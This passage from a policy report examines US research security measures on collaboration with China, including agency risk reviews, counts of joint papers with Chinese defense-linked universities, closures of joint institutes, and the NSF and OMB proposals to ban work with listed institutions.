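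Defense officials would first check whether her visiting title came with any of the nine kinds of conduct. If it did not, the title would not be a problem. The old grant would require mitigation, because a Chinese state university counts as an entity of concern even if it is on no list. The paper would also require mitigation, even if the co-author's university joined the Entity List after it came out, because officials use the lists in force at the time of review. They are not supposed to reject her over the paper alone. But if she had named the co-author as a partner on the drone project, or planned to use equipment from the listed university, the department would have to reject her unless a senior official granted a waiver.

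### NSF's TRUST process

NSF reviews proposals differently. Its *Trusted Research Using Safeguards and Transparency (TRUST)* (2024) describes a decision tree with three branches, which the agency first tried on quantum research in fiscal year 2025 and planned to extend to AI and other key technologies in later phases. Stony Brook University's *National Science Foundation (NSF) Research Security Guidance*, which describes the rules as of the second half of 2026, says NSF may apply the national security part to critical and emerging technologies.

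Under TRUST, analysts would first check the professor's current appointments and research support. They would probably find nothing of concern, because her grant has ended, her visiting title is with an unlisted university, and co-authorship does not count as an appointment. They would then look for anything she had failed to disclose. If she had left out the visiting title because it was unpaid, they might notice it on one of her papers and contact her university.

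The last branch concerns the research itself. A team of five or six, including program staff and subject experts, would consider whether the work had foreseeable national security uses, as drone navigation does. If the team found enough risk, NSF would negotiate safeguards with the university. Clare Zhang (2024) reports in *Getting to 'Yes'* that Rebecca Keiser, NSF's head of research security, cited more frequent progress reports as an example. NSF might also ask defense officials whether the project had moved into their area.

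The Defense Department would thus impose conditions because of a three-year-old paper, but its matrix does not cover the drone. NSF would be more interested in the drone than in the paper. Neither review would normally cover a Chinese doctoral student on the project unless the university had named the student as key personnel.

Congress had asked NSF for a list of sensitive research areas. A second JASON report, in 2024, led NSF to advise against one, because a list could restrict harmless work and miss less obvious risks. Reviewing each project separately avoids these problems but takes much more effort, and NSF receives more than 43,000 proposals a year. Kelvin Droegemeier, a former White House science official, pointed out that applicants could also leave sensitive uses out of their proposals. Those uses might then appear only in annual reports, which receive less scrutiny.

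### Costs and differences between agencies

A researcher who applies to several agencies may face several sets of rules. In September 2025 the Army Research Laboratory was still using its own risk rubric, according to COGR, although DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, had adopted the Defense Department's matrix. The Energy Department made training compulsory seven months before NSF did. Keiser said it was "just not okay" for one researcher to face three different mitigation plans, but she also worried that a common approach would sink to the lowest common denominator. NSF, NIH and the departments of Energy, Defense and Agriculture do now accept the same condensed training course. It comes from SECURE, an NSF-backed program that is to receive $67 million over five years to help universities with research security.

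Universities pay for staff, training, paperwork and secure computer systems while their federal funding is under pressure. A widely quoted estimate from JASON's 2024 report is that security could add $1 million to $3 million a year to a medium or large research program, roughly doubling its cost. That figure covers guarded buildings and restricted access to information, so it is a poor guide to the cost of disclosure.

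Some of the burden falls on researchers. Sophia Economou, who directs a quantum center at Virginia Tech, told Physics Today that NSF's extra review could leave gaps in funding, which would be hardest on young faculty seeking tenure. A physics professor originally from China gave a talk in Shanghai and paid for the local travel and lodging to avoid explaining Chinese money. The professor also stopped publishing with anyone who listed a Chinese affiliation, which the federal rules don't require.

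It is hard to know how much misconduct the system catches. Michael Shannon of IPTalons, a company that sells risk assessments and so has an interest in finding problems, estimates that 75 to 80 percent of federally funded researchers have failed to report something. He thinks most of these omissions are paperwork errors and 3 to 5 percent are deliberate.

### Do the rules protect ideas?

Cole Donovan, who formerly handled research security at the White House science office, argues in *Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem* (2026) that NSPM-33 protects the government's money from people but not ideas. He points out that an applicant whom an agency rejects over foreign ties still has the idea and now has a reason to seek money elsewhere, possibly in China. A rejection on security grounds may even lead the applicant to think the idea is good.

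Donovan's best-known example is Qian Xuesen, a founder of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, whom the United States deported in the 1950s on suspicion of communist sympathies. Qian went on to build China's missile program. Another is Erdal Arıkan, who returned to Turkey for lack of American funding and whose coding method Huawei later used in 5G networks. Neither man lost a grant because of a disclosure form. Their cases show how much a country can lose when a scientist leaves, but not how often security reviews cause scientists to leave. Donovan says officials have briefed him on other cases, but he does not describe them.

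Donovan also thinks the rules focus on the wrong places. Companies fund most advanced technology development, and grant conditions do not apply to it. NSF and NIH have no officials who can classify a new result, so they must refer it to another agency, and he has heard that this almost never happens. He would give the heads of such agencies the power to classify the few results that need protection and leave the rest open, since information cannot be both public and out of China's reach.

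The argument for disclosure is that it restricts research less than the alternatives do. JASON called it "our main defense" against foreign influence, especially influence through rewards, deception and coercion. Disclosure can expose a duplicate laboratory or an obligation to send unpublished results abroad, and it does so without closing a field or excluding foreign students. It cannot keep a published idea from China, but Donovan quotes a JASON estimate showing that the secure buildings and access controls needed to protect ideas directly would cost far more. NSF shares Donovan's worry about rejected applicants, which Keiser gave as a reason to reduce risks where possible and still fund the work.

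This defense is weaker when agencies use disclosures mainly to punish or reject people. JASON wanted hidden ties to carry penalties similar to those for faking data. Donovan notes that some scientists accused of research misconduct have returned to their laboratories, while nearly half of those NIH investigated over foreign ties lost their jobs.

Agencies have also become less willing to fund researchers who disclose certain ties. In January 2026 the Defense Department ordered a shared database of risk reviews and, where practicable, automated vetting and continuous monitoring, according to the Department of War's *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*. In July NSF announced a coming ban on collaboration with listed organizations, according to the University of Kentucky's notice to its researchers, *Forthcoming NSF Research Security Policy on Collaborations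 with Restricted Entities* (2026). Universities had already asked Congress in February to avoid duplicative requirements, in AAU's *Actions Taken to Address Foreign Security Threats, Undue Foreign Interference* (2026). After the Defense Department sent an audit order to 30 universities, Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education objected to the implication that they were not good partners on security, ClearanceJobs reported. She said universities had helped create the list the department was using.

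## Chinese military-linked universities and the closure of joint institutes

The Defense Department asks about a researcher's Chinese co-authors because much of China's military research takes place in universities, including some that also teach civilian subjects such as accounting and nursing. Since 2024, Republicans in Congress have used counts of joint papers to press American universities to cut these ties. By late 2025, at least a dozen universities had left a joint school or degree program in China.

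### Defense research inside Chinese universities

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese policy of sharing research, people and equipment between the armed forces and civilian institutions. Companies may also benefit from work done in military laboratories. The policy covers every Chinese institution that does research, but some do far more for the military than others. *CCP on the Quad* (2024), a report by the Republican staff of the House Select Committee on the CCP and a second House committee, sorts universities with defense ties into four groups.

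China's armed forces run some universities directly, including the National University of Defense Technology. Another seven, known as the "Seven Sons of National Defence," belong to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology: Beihang University, Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Institute of Technology, Harbin Engineering University, Northwestern Polytechnical University, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, and Nanjing University of Science and Technology. According to the report, the Seven Sons spend about half their research budgets on projects with clear military uses, and as many as half of their doctoral graduates go to work in the defense sector.

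A much larger group of about 60 universities answers partly to the State Administration for Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense (SASTIND), the agency that oversees the defense industry. It includes Tsinghua and Peking, two of the country's most prestigious universities. The last group is civilian universities with a defense laboratory, a designated defense field or permission to do classified work. More than 150 of China's roughly 3,000 higher education institutions have this permission.

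A foreign scientist may not realize that a partner works in a defense laboratory. Stoff, Sava and Eads (2026), in *Are Research Security Policies in the US Working?*, identified 45 Chinese government-designated defense laboratories that had published with Americans. Only two used the word "defense" in any English version of their names. One of the others, a welding laboratory at Harbin Institute of Technology, is run jointly with China's main missile maker. Stoff and his co-authors, who wrote for a non-profit that advises institutions on research security, believe the laboratories leave the word out deliberately. They also cite a study by the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, but take no position on its prediction that a merger of civilian and defense laboratories into one national system will make the military ones even harder to identify.

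The best-known guide to these institutions is the China Defence Universities Tracker, which the Australian Strategic Policy Institute launched in 2019. It relies heavily on Chinese-language sources and received some of its funding from the US government, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Fox in the Henhouse*. The tracker rates the risk of working with each institution as very high, high, medium or low, based on factors such as its defense laboratories, classified work and any links to espionage. Each rating covers a whole university, so it doesn't distinguish missile engineers from linguists on the same campus. An American university can use the tracker to decide which partners to look at closely, but it still has to check what a particular department does.

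### Counts of joint papers

Four studies have looked for defense ties by counting American papers with Chinese partners. *CCP on the Quad* summarizes one of them, by the Naval Criminal Investigative Service.

| Study | Papers counted | Total | With defense-linked partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CCP on the Quad* | Pentagon-funded, with a co-author in China, 2014–2024 | 8,829 | More than 2,000 |
| Naval Criminal Investigative Service | Funded by Navy, Air Force and Army research offices, with a partner in China, 2019–2024 | About 5,000 | More than 2,500 |
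| *Fox in the Henhouse* | Pentagon-funded, with a partner in China, June 2023–June 2025 | About 1,400 | More than 700 |
| Stoff and colleagues | Any American co-author and one of the 45 defense laboratories, January 2019–July 2025 | 1,793 | All |

The figures in the last column depend on what counts as a defense tie. *Fox in the Henhouse* includes all the universities that SASTIND helps supervise, so a paper with a mathematician at Peking University counts the same as one with an officer at the National University of Defense Technology. Stoff and colleagues used a much narrower definition, so their total is harder to dismiss. The studies are not fully independent, because Jeffrey Stoff and LJ Eads also supplied data and software for *Fox in the Henhouse*.

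AI is a fairly small part of this work. *CCP on the Quad* classed 695 of the Pentagon-funded papers, about 8 percent, as AI and autonomy, compared with 2,194 as advanced materials and 17 as hypersonics. In Stoff and colleagues' data, three materials laboratories account for a third of the papers. The University of Tennessee, Knoxville, had the most papers of any university, at 88, and most came from one senior professor's long partnership with a group at Central South University. Removing a few such partnerships would change the totals considerably.

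The dollar figures need even more care. Stoff and colleagues report that the federal government spent at least $943.5 million on research that involved the defense laboratories, nearly 72 percent of it from the National Science Foundation. Their total includes the full value of every grant acknowledged in the 313 papers with federal funding, although a large grant may support dozens of papers, only one of which has a Chinese co-author. Some papers also don't name their funders or grant numbers, so Stoff and colleagues say the total is too low. The committee's figure for the Pentagon has a similar problem. *Pentagon-funded research at colleges has aided the Chinese military*, an Associated Press story in The Republic, puts it at more than $2.5 billion across some 700 grants, while the committee's own report refers to just over 300.

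One of the committee's AI examples is a 2025 paper by researchers at Arizona State, the University of Texas at Austin, Beihang and Shanghai Jiao Tong. It concerns Markov decision processes, which are mathematical models of a series of choices whose results depend partly on chance. The Navy had paid for the work under a grant to plan missions for swarms of autonomous systems that could withstand attack. NASA also contributed, so the committee suspects a breach of the same funding rule that prosecutors cited against Anming Hu. The Navy had a military use in mind, but these models are also standard tools in robotics and logistics. The example does not show that Beihang learned anything from the collaboration that it could not have read in the paper.

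Two other papers, both about neural mechanisms, had coauthors from Washington University in St. Louis and Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state institution in Shenzhen that has an AI supercomputer and runs cyberattack and defense exercises. The committee's concern is the laboratory's other work and its partners, which include the National University of Defense Technology.

The Spectator Australia reported that a study of papers from 2020 to 2025 found American universities working with two state-backed AI laboratories in Zhejiang and Shanghai. The Shanghai laboratory had worked with MIT, Stanford and Berkeley on QDTrack, a system that tracks objects in video. Police can use such a system to follow people in a crowd, and driverless cars need much the same ability to avoid hitting people. Zhejiang Lab received $1.25 billion from its provincial government between 2021 and 2023, according to NTD's *Western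 Universities Freely Share AI Research With Chinese Labs*. With that money, it could probably have paid for much of this research without American partners.

British researchers and military-linked Chinese institutes together published an average of more than 1,500 papers a year from 2020 to 2024, according to *From Innovation to Weaponisation* (2025) by Strider, a company that sells security intelligence. In August 2026 the House committee announced a report on Harvard (*Select Committee Investigation*, 2026). That report counted more than 140 Harvard papers written with the Seven Sons, according to Salinas's *Ivy League Elite Quietly Collaborated With China's Top Defense Universities*.

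It is hard to tell from these counts whether the newer funding rules have worked. Papers appear long after the research begins, and *Fox in the Henhouse* acknowledges that the Pentagon had awarded many of the grants before the period it studied. Wagner similarly calls co-authorship in general an indirect trace of what funders do. Still, Stoff and colleagues had expected a clear drop by 2024, five years after agencies began warning universities, but found only a modest one.

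The Pentagon responded to the committee's reports with a memo dated December 9, 2025. The memo ordered that damage assessments of selected cases begin within 45 days, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *ICYMI* (2026). The department later went further and ordered 30 universities to audit their own ties.

### The closures

Joint institutes are schools or research centers in China that an American and a Chinese university run together, mostly for Chinese students. Chinese law requires a Chinese majority on the governing board and a Communist Party organization inside the institute. House committees identified 21 institutes as especially risky and opened inquiries into nine. By September 2025, eight of the nine American partners had decided to leave, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Joint Institutes, Divided Loyalties* (2025).

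Georgia Tech was the first prominent case. It had taught in Shenzhen since 2014, and in 2016 it agreed with Tianjin University and the city government to set up the Georgia Tech Shenzhen Institute. The city promised $8.6 million in special and start-up funds, Tianjin University promised $1.54 million, and Georgia Tech put in $28,000. The institute granted Georgia Tech degrees and concentrated on fields such as microelectronics and AI. In December 2020 the US Commerce Department put Tianjin University on its Entity List. Georgia Tech then dropped plans for a doctoral program and limited enrollment to a tenth of what it had planned.

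It announced its departure on September 6, 2024, saying the partnership was "no longer tenable" because Tianjin was still on the list. The roughly 300 students already admitted would be able to finish their degrees.

The Tsinghua-Berkeley Shenzhen Institute did much more research. According to Lab Manager, its founders began with three areas: nanotechnology and nanomedicine, clean energy, and data science with the next-generation internet. By 2018 the Shenzhen government had committed at least $220 million. Berkeley held four of the 11 board seats. *CCP on the Quad* found that 14 Berkeley professors had worked on federal grants worth more than $18.5 million while teaching at the institute, and that the institute's researchers had published 107 papers with Harbin Institute of Technology alone.

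Shortly before that report came out in September 2024, Berkeley told the committees that it had started giving up its ownership of the institute. The committees presented this as a response to their security findings. Berkeley and Georgia Tech disputed many of those findings, according to WebJosh's *U.S. Research Aided Chinese Military Technology, House Republicans Say*. Under terms published by the University of California, if either side ended the agreement, the two universities would dissolve the institute or Tsinghua would take over Berkeley's share. Tsinghua already had another graduate school in Shenzhen that shared professors with the institute, so it was well placed to keep teaching the students under its own name.

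The University of Michigan announced on January 10, 2025, that it would end its two-decade partnership with Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Their joint institute had trained engineers and paid for biomedical and energy research (Picciano, *University of Michigan ends 20-year partnership in China!*). Michigan's president, Santa Ono, said the university had to prioritize national security as well as its partnerships abroad (AsAmNews, 2025).

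Three months earlier, federal prosecutors had charged five former Michigan students from the program over a 2023 visit to the area around Camp Grayling, a military training site. The criminal complaint accused them of misleading investigators about the trip and conspiring to clear photos from their phones, according to an Associated Press account quoted by The College Fix. The House committee later wrote that the charge was using drones to watch the camp, but the complaint's accusations, though serious, did not include spying.

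The school in Shanghai appears to have continued operating after the partnership ended. Its website still used the joint name in July 2025, and by September the school was announcing new research as the SJTU Global College. Michigan stopped taking part in the teaching and research, but the Chinese university kept the building, the staff and most likely the students.

Pittsburgh, Illinois, Oakland, Detroit Mercy and Eastern Michigan had also decided to leave by September 2025. The following month, the House Select Committee on the CCP added Miami, Arizona, Saint Martin's and the Florida Institute of Technology in *Universities Step Up, End China Ties* (2025). The list gives no dates or reasons. Arizona is listed for ending a partnership with Hebei University of Technology, but not for its joint master's program with Harbin Institute of Technology, one of the Seven Sons.

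Of the nine universities under investigation, only Duke had not agreed to leave its Chinese partnership. Duke Kunshan University, its joint venture with Wuhan University, teaches data science and AI, and some of its students spend time on Duke's American campus. The committee objects that new students at Duke Kunshan take part in military-style drills. These drills are weak evidence of a special link to the army because they are a routine part of the first year at Chinese universities.

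### What passes through contact

*CCP on the Quad*, the House committees' report, accepts that openness suits most research. Its main argument is that in sensitive fields American researchers also pass on tacit knowledge, or practical skill, when they teach, visit or run a laboratory in China. If so, it would not matter much that anyone can read the results.

Critics doubt that the evidence supports such broad restrictions. According to ABC News' *US-China research has given Beijing's military technology a boost, House GOP says*, Abigail Coplin, who studies Chinese science policy at Vassar College, agreed that federal money should not advance China's military but called for more discussion of which research is not a security matter and of the harm that too much security can do. Stoff and colleagues themselves call publication data a crude measure. They did not assess whether any particular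 Chinese technology had advanced and could not tell whether a joint paper came from a formal partnership or from a few emails.

There is better evidence that contact with American researchers transfers something that published papers do not. Aghion and colleagues found that Chinese researchers who had depended on American co-authors published fewer papers in top journals after relations worsened, even though they could still read American work. The co-authors may have supplied tacit knowledge, but they could also have supplied better English or a well-known name. The study did not measure military capability.

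The committee's AI case involves a much closer relationship than co-authorship. *CCP on the Quad* calls its subject "Researcher 2," but the career it describes is that of Song-Chun Zhu, the former head of UCLA's computer vision center. Over three decades he received at least $30 million in American federal grants, some for military work on robot autonomy. In 2004 he founded an institute near Wuhan that shared students and visitors with his UCLA center. In 2020 he began training doctoral students at Beijing Institute of Technology, and he later founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which has hired more than 30 scientists educated at leading American and British universities, many from his old group.

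This is a convincing example of expertise moving to China. But most of it moved with Zhu and his former colleagues, and a ban on joint papers would not have kept them in Los Angeles. The committee also found at least seven recent papers by the Beijing institute's researchers that acknowledged American military funding. These suggest some contact continued, though they add little to what the institute gained by hiring people.

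The committee has more direct evidence in materials science. It obtained a document attributed to the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a government body, about an American professor's 12-year partnership with a Chinese institution. According to the document, the partnership helped China develop materials and technologies for advanced weapons. Officials may exaggerate when they praise a foreign partner, but the document is still a Chinese account of a military benefit. The committee has weaker evidence for its claim that another American's work on a new form of nitrogen helped lay the groundwork for new nuclear weapons, because that claim relies heavily on reports in the Chinese press.

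The United States also gains knowledge from joint research. A Georgia Tech physicist and partners at Tianjin University developed the first working graphene semiconductor, announced in 2024. Most of the work took place in Tianjin, and both universities could use the results. The committee replies that China gains twice, by learning from open American research and by restricting what foreigners can see in China. That is a fair complaint about reciprocity, but it does not show that the United States would have had the semiconductor sooner by working alone.

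In another report from September 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP argues that calling research "fundamental" makes it easier to exploit, since China can turn open findings into weapons. This is hard to reconcile with the argument about tacit knowledge. Chinese engineers can read published findings without an American co-author, so ending partnerships would do little to stop them if those findings are the danger. If the danger is instead practical skill, the government should worry most about long visits and shared laboratories, which a count of papers measures poorly.

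The case against the institutes that only teach is weaker still. The University of Houston said its engineering program with Dalian Maritime University involved no research and no exchange of intellectual property, Texas Scorecard reported. The committee answers that teaching at scale gives China lasting access to American expertise, often from universities with federal credentials in fields such as cybersecurity. Engineering courses help train people who may later build weapons, but they mostly cover material the same students could study in the United States without an export license. The committee's list of risky programs also includes accounting at Beijing Institute of Technology and nursing at three other universities, apparently because of those universities' other activities.

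Contracts can provide better evidence than author lists. The Berkeley institute, for example, signed a $19 million research agreement that gave a company first claim to commercialize the resulting inventions. The company belonged to Tsinghua Tongfang, a group whose subsidiaries supply the Chinese military. Counting joint papers would not have uncovered that arrangement. Universities keep such agreements on file, along with records of visitors and shared equipment, so the audits the Pentagon ordered could reveal much more than the published counts have.

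## Bans on working with listed institutions and countries

Risk reviews such as the Defense Department's matrix and NSF's TRUST process let officials decide that a particular collaboration is harmless or can be made safe. A ban on working with listed institutions or countries removes most of that discretion. NASA has been under such a ban since 2011, and in 2026 the White House budget office and NSF each announced plans for much broader bans.

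### The Wolf Amendment and the section 1286 list

In April 2011 Congress added a clause to a spending act at the urging of Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican who oversaw NASA's budget in the House. The clause, known as the Wolf Amendment, bars NASA and the White House science office from spending money on bilateral work with China or any Chinese-owned company unless a law specifically authorizes it. Congress has renewed it in later spending acts, and newer versions also let NASA proceed if it certifies to Congress, after consulting the FBI, that a project carries no risk of passing on sensitive technology. NASA used this exception in 2023 to let scientists it funds apply to study Moon samples that a Chinese probe had brought back.

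The amendment covers only bilateral work, so NASA can take part in multinational projects and meetings that include China. NASA officials misread it in 2013 and turned Chinese scientists away from a conference on the Kepler space telescope. Several American astronomers said they would boycott the meeting. Wolf then told NASA that his amendment did not apply to a multinational conference, and the agency let the Chinese scientists register.

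The Defense Department's list names institutions instead of a country. Section 1286 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, as later amended, requires the department to list foreign academic institutions that meet any of several tests. An institution qualifies if, for example, it has a history of improper technology transfer or espionage, takes direction from a foreign military or intelligence service, or hides such connections. In 2026 the department added leading Chinese universities to the list. Proposals to work with a listed institution are normally rejected, so adding a university can lead the department to reject a proposal even though neither the research nor the partner has changed.

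### The SAFE Research Act

House Republicans tried to enact a much wider ban in 2025. John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, sponsored the SAFE Research Act, which was part of the House version of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026. It would have denied federal science funding to researchers who had worked in the previous five years with institutions tied to China or another adversary country. Co-writing papers or supervising students could count as working together.

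The Wolf Amendment restricts how NASA can spend its money, whereas this bill would have disqualified people, including for work that was legal when they did it. Universities and hundreds of researchers objected, and Congress left the measure out of the final act in December 2025.

The *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act*, a later Senate bill that has not become law, is closer to the NASA model. It would bar recipients from using federal research awards to collaborate with any entity on a US government restricted list.

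### The OMB proposal

On May 29, 2026, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed to rewrite its common rules for federal grants. Most of the changes in the proposal, *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026), are unrelated to China, but two sections would restrict foreign research partnerships at every grant-making agency.

Section 200.220 would forbid recipients to spend federal money on any "bilateral or multilateral collaboration, agreement, program, or activity" with a covered foreign country or entity. The ban would apply to research, travel, technical assistance and indirect costs (the share of a grant that pays for things like buildings and administration). Universities could still use other money for such partnerships. But a professor with a private grant for work with China might have to show that federal money covered none of its indirect costs, which is hard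 in a shared laboratory.

A country would be covered if any federal law or executive order designated it as a foreign adversary, as a "country of particular concern," or as subject to sanctions or restrictions relating to national security, defense or intelligence. US law already uses "country of particular concern" for countries that the State Department considers severe violators of religious freedom. These have included Saudi Arabia and Pakistan as well as China, so the ban could apply to countries that Washington treats as security partners.

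Covered entities would include anything that a covered country owns or controls, organizations on certain federal lists, and affiliates of a covered country's military, intelligence or security services. The state runs nearly all of China's major universities, so the ban would apply to them even if they were not listed. An agency head could make an exception only after finding that the activity posed no risk to national security and was in the national interest.

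Section 200.202(e) covers all foreign partners, including allies. Research awards would have to go to organizations formed under American law, unless a statute provided otherwise or a senior political appointee found a compelling interest. Agencies would also apply a "domestic-first framework," which would require a justification for work done abroad or by a foreign organization. They would consider, for instance, whether the foreign partner had expertise, data or patients that were not reasonably available in the United States. A Canadian university could receive part of an American university's grant but could rarely get its own.

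Another provision would stop researchers from using grants to pay journals' publication fees, including open-access fees, unless a statute required it or the agency approved in advance. This would make publishing federally funded results more expensive, whoever the co-authors were.

OMB justifies section 200.220 by arguing that Congress has already found foreign collaboration risky at some agencies, and that one standard for all agencies would reduce the risk to the whole government. The ban includes indirect costs so that recipients cannot get around it through their accounting. OMB relies heavily on the Wolf Amendment in its explanation and gives no example of a collaboration that did harm at an agency the amendment does not cover.

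The Association of American Universities (AAU, 2026), which represents 69 leading research universities, told OMB that its proposed rule stretched a narrow law. Congress limited the Wolf Amendment to two agencies, one country and bilateral work, and OMB would remove all three limits by regulation. An earlier brief by AAU and two similar groups, COGR and APLU, *OMB Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance* (2026), instead described NASA's restriction as already covering multilateral work.

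Congress had considered and dropped a broad ban, the SAFE Research Act, only months earlier, which supports the association's argument. But OMB has legal authority to set government-wide financial rules for grants, and the bill's failure does not settle how far that authority goes.

The association's practical complaints are harder to answer. Several departments maintain the designations that section 200.220 relies on and update them at different times, and the proposal does not define ownership, control or affiliation. It sets no deadline for deciding on exceptions and provides no way to appeal. The association expected cautious universities to drop harmless projects as a result. If OMB kept the ban, the association wanted the government to publish a single list of restricted partners and to protect universities that had checked the list at the time. It also asked OMB to exempt existing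 grants.

OMB had planned to put the rules into effect on October 1. On August 2, Senate appropriators announced a bipartisan stopgap spending deal that would block them, according to Roll Call's *Senate’s funding patch adds Trump requests but blocks grant rule* (2026). The Senate passed it 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, and President Trump signed it on September 2, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026).

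These lopsided votes are weak evidence of what Congress thinks of research with China. The stopgap also kept the government open, and much of the opposition to OMB's proposal concerned other parts of it, such as allowing political appointees to overrule scientific reviewers and agencies to end grants when their priorities change.

The block bars OMB from finalizing this rule or a substantially similar one through December 11, 2026. Congress had not extended it by November 18, when AIBS, a biologists' association, asked its members to lobby for an extension (*Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, 2026). AIBS also wanted Congress to clarify that the block applied to individual agencies, because some were already writing parts of the proposal into their own policies.

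### NSF's ban on listed entities

NSF announced its own ban on July 8, 2026, in a letter to researchers. The law firm Steptoe's *New NSF Policy on Collaborations With Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* (2026) describes two main restrictions. NSF money may not pay for research with an organization on certain government lists, or with its employees. The senior and key researchers on an NSF grant also may not hold a position at a listed organization or receive research support from one, even for unrelated work. Both they and their university must certify compliance when they submit a proposal.

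Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists* counts 12 lists that the letter refers to, including the section 1286 list. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists* excerpts a *Science* article reporting that the policy would end NSF-funded work with nearly all Chinese research institutions. That is probably an overstatement if it covers every institution, because the same article puts the number of listed Chinese organizations in the hundreds, and China has far more universities than that. It may be nearly true of the universities and laboratories that American scientists work with most often.

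The new NSF and OMB policies would restrict the professor with the drone project in different ways. NSF's ban would not disqualify her for her three-year-old paper with a scientist at a listed university, but she could not include that scientist in the project. She could keep her visiting title at the other university, which is on no list. OMB's rule would also let her keep the title, but it would bar her from spending federal money on work with that university because the Chinese state runs it.

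The ban departs from the case-by-case approach that NSF defended two years earlier. NSF now considers its existing safeguards insufficient. Moolenaar called the change "commendable and commonsense" and wanted every agency to do the same (Quaggin, 2026, *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*). The Chinese science ministry's newspaper warned that the ban could damage scientific cooperation (Science and Technology Daily, 2026, *NSF's China Entity Ban Risks Undermining Scientific Collaboration*).

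NSF said it would introduce the ban in fiscal year 2027, which began on October 1, but its letter didn't give an exact date or define "collaboration." The University of Kentucky told its researchers that NSF seemed to interpret the word broadly and that the policy might affect co-authorship.

In November, NSF announced that it would not, for now, go ahead with the new grant rules it had been drafting to match OMB's proposal (van Deelen, 2026, *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now*). According to AIBS, the agency removed the provisions that rested solely on that proposal. The ban on listed entities came from NSF's own July letter, so the November decision gives researchers no reason to think that the agency has abandoned the ban.

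### NeurIPS and the IEEE

Scientific societies and conferences also have to decide what American restrictions require of them, and two prominent ones went further than the law.

In May 2019 the Commerce Department added the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei to its export-control Entity List. Later that month the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society based in New York, told its editors that Huawei employees could stay on its journals' editorial boards but could no longer review papers or handle manuscripts. The society worried that sending an unpublished paper to a Huawei engineer might count as an export of technology.

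Chinese scientists protested as soon as the instructions leaked. Haixia Zhang, a professor at Peking University, resigned from two IEEE editorial boards, and the China Computer Federation, the country's main association of computer scientists, suspended some ties with IEEE. On June 2, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules, IEEE let Huawei employees review papers again. The export regulations had already allowed this, because their exclusion for published work covers manuscripts that authors send to journal reviewers.

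The NeurIPS machine-learning conference made a similar mistake in March 2026. The events took about two weeks:

- In the middle of the month, the organizers published a handbook for that year's conference. It said that NeurIPS, as an American organization, could not provide services such as peer review and publication to institutions under US sanctions. A link led to a government search tool that covered far more organizations than those with which American sanctions forbid dealings. Huawei was among them.
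- As news of the clause spread, some Chinese researchers turned down invitations to help run the review process, and the China Computer Federation called for a boycott.
- On March 26 the China Association for Science and Technology, a large state-backed body, said it would stop paying for scholars to attend NeurIPS. It also said it would no longer count papers at the 2026 conference when it evaluated researchers.
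- By March 27 the organizers had apologized and narrowed the clause. They blamed a miscommunication with their lawyers and said the tool covered many restrictions that NeurIPS did not have to follow.

The revised clause applied to the Treasury Department's list of Specially Designated Nationals, people and organizations with whom Americans may have almost no dealings. Other lists have much narrower effects. Huawei, for example, is on a different Treasury list, which stops Americans from trading certain companies' securities but doesn't affect whether a conference may review a Huawei engineer's paper.

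Even strict sanctions allow considerable publishing. Congress exempted "informational materials" from most sanctions in 1988, but the Treasury Department long applied the exemption only to finished works. In 2003 it told the IEEE that editing papers from Iran might require a license. It reversed itself in April 2004, ruling that the IEEE could review and edit such papers without one.

The Chinese associations had considerable influence in both disputes because the organizers needed Chinese authors and reviewers. A laboratory can't put the same pressure on its university's lawyers when it loses a Chinese partner because they read the rules too cautiously.

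### Simple rules and their costs

Bans take less work to run than individual reviews. A university employee can check a partner's name against a list in minutes, whereas a single TRUST review can occupy a whole team. Bans can also be fairer to individual scientists. Anming Hu's case depended partly on whether he understood that NASA's restriction applied to a Chinese university, and he could have checked a clear list before he applied. Consistency is another argument for bans, since a government that restricts business with an organization for security reasons has little reason to pay scientists to work with it.

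But much of the saving disappears if researchers can't tell what the ban covers. An NSF applicant must check a dozen lists, find out whether each foreign colleague works for a listed organization, and guess whether a joint paper counts as collaboration. Steptoe warns that a recklessly false certification could lead to a suit under the False Claims Act. A university facing that risk has good reason to refuse doubtful cases, and nobody will record the research it gives up. A single official list and a plain definition of collaboration would solve much of this problem at little cost.

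They would not make the lists a better guide to which research is dangerous. UCSF, a medical university in San Francisco, points out that agencies drew up these lists under different laws and for different purposes. For example, the Federal Communications Commission lists equipment makers because of risks to American networks, while Customs and Border Protection is concerned with imports made with forced labor. Supporters of the ban consider this breadth intentional, since Moolenaar's statement cited human rights abuses as well as national security. But a listing for forced labor does not show that a joint project would reveal anything useful to the Chinese military. Even the section 1286 list, which concerns research, covers whole universities rather than particular kinds of research.

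A list can also miss dangerous work. NSF's ban would allow a project on drone navigation with an unlisted Chinese university while blocking one on crop disease with a listed university, although TRUST could still catch the drone project. OMB's approach would close that gap by covering every state university in China, but it would also block far more harmless work.

The case for a ban is therefore strongest when the partner itself poses the risk. A university run by the Chinese military is a plausible example, because almost any long visit or shared laboratory there could pass on useful skills. The case is much weaker for a large civilian university with a few defense laboratories, because officials could restrict only those laboratories. To do so, they would have to identify the laboratories and keep up with changes in their names and staff, work that a blanket ban is meant to avoid.

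## Research security in the EU, the UK, Canada and Australia

NSF's planned ban on work with listed institutions would block harmless projects along with risky ones. Canada tries to avoid this by refusing a grant only when the research is in a sensitive field and someone on the team has ties to a listed institution. The UK, Australia and the EU prefer rules that name no country, although all three make exceptions.

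| Rule | What triggers it | Who decides | What it covers | Result of a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
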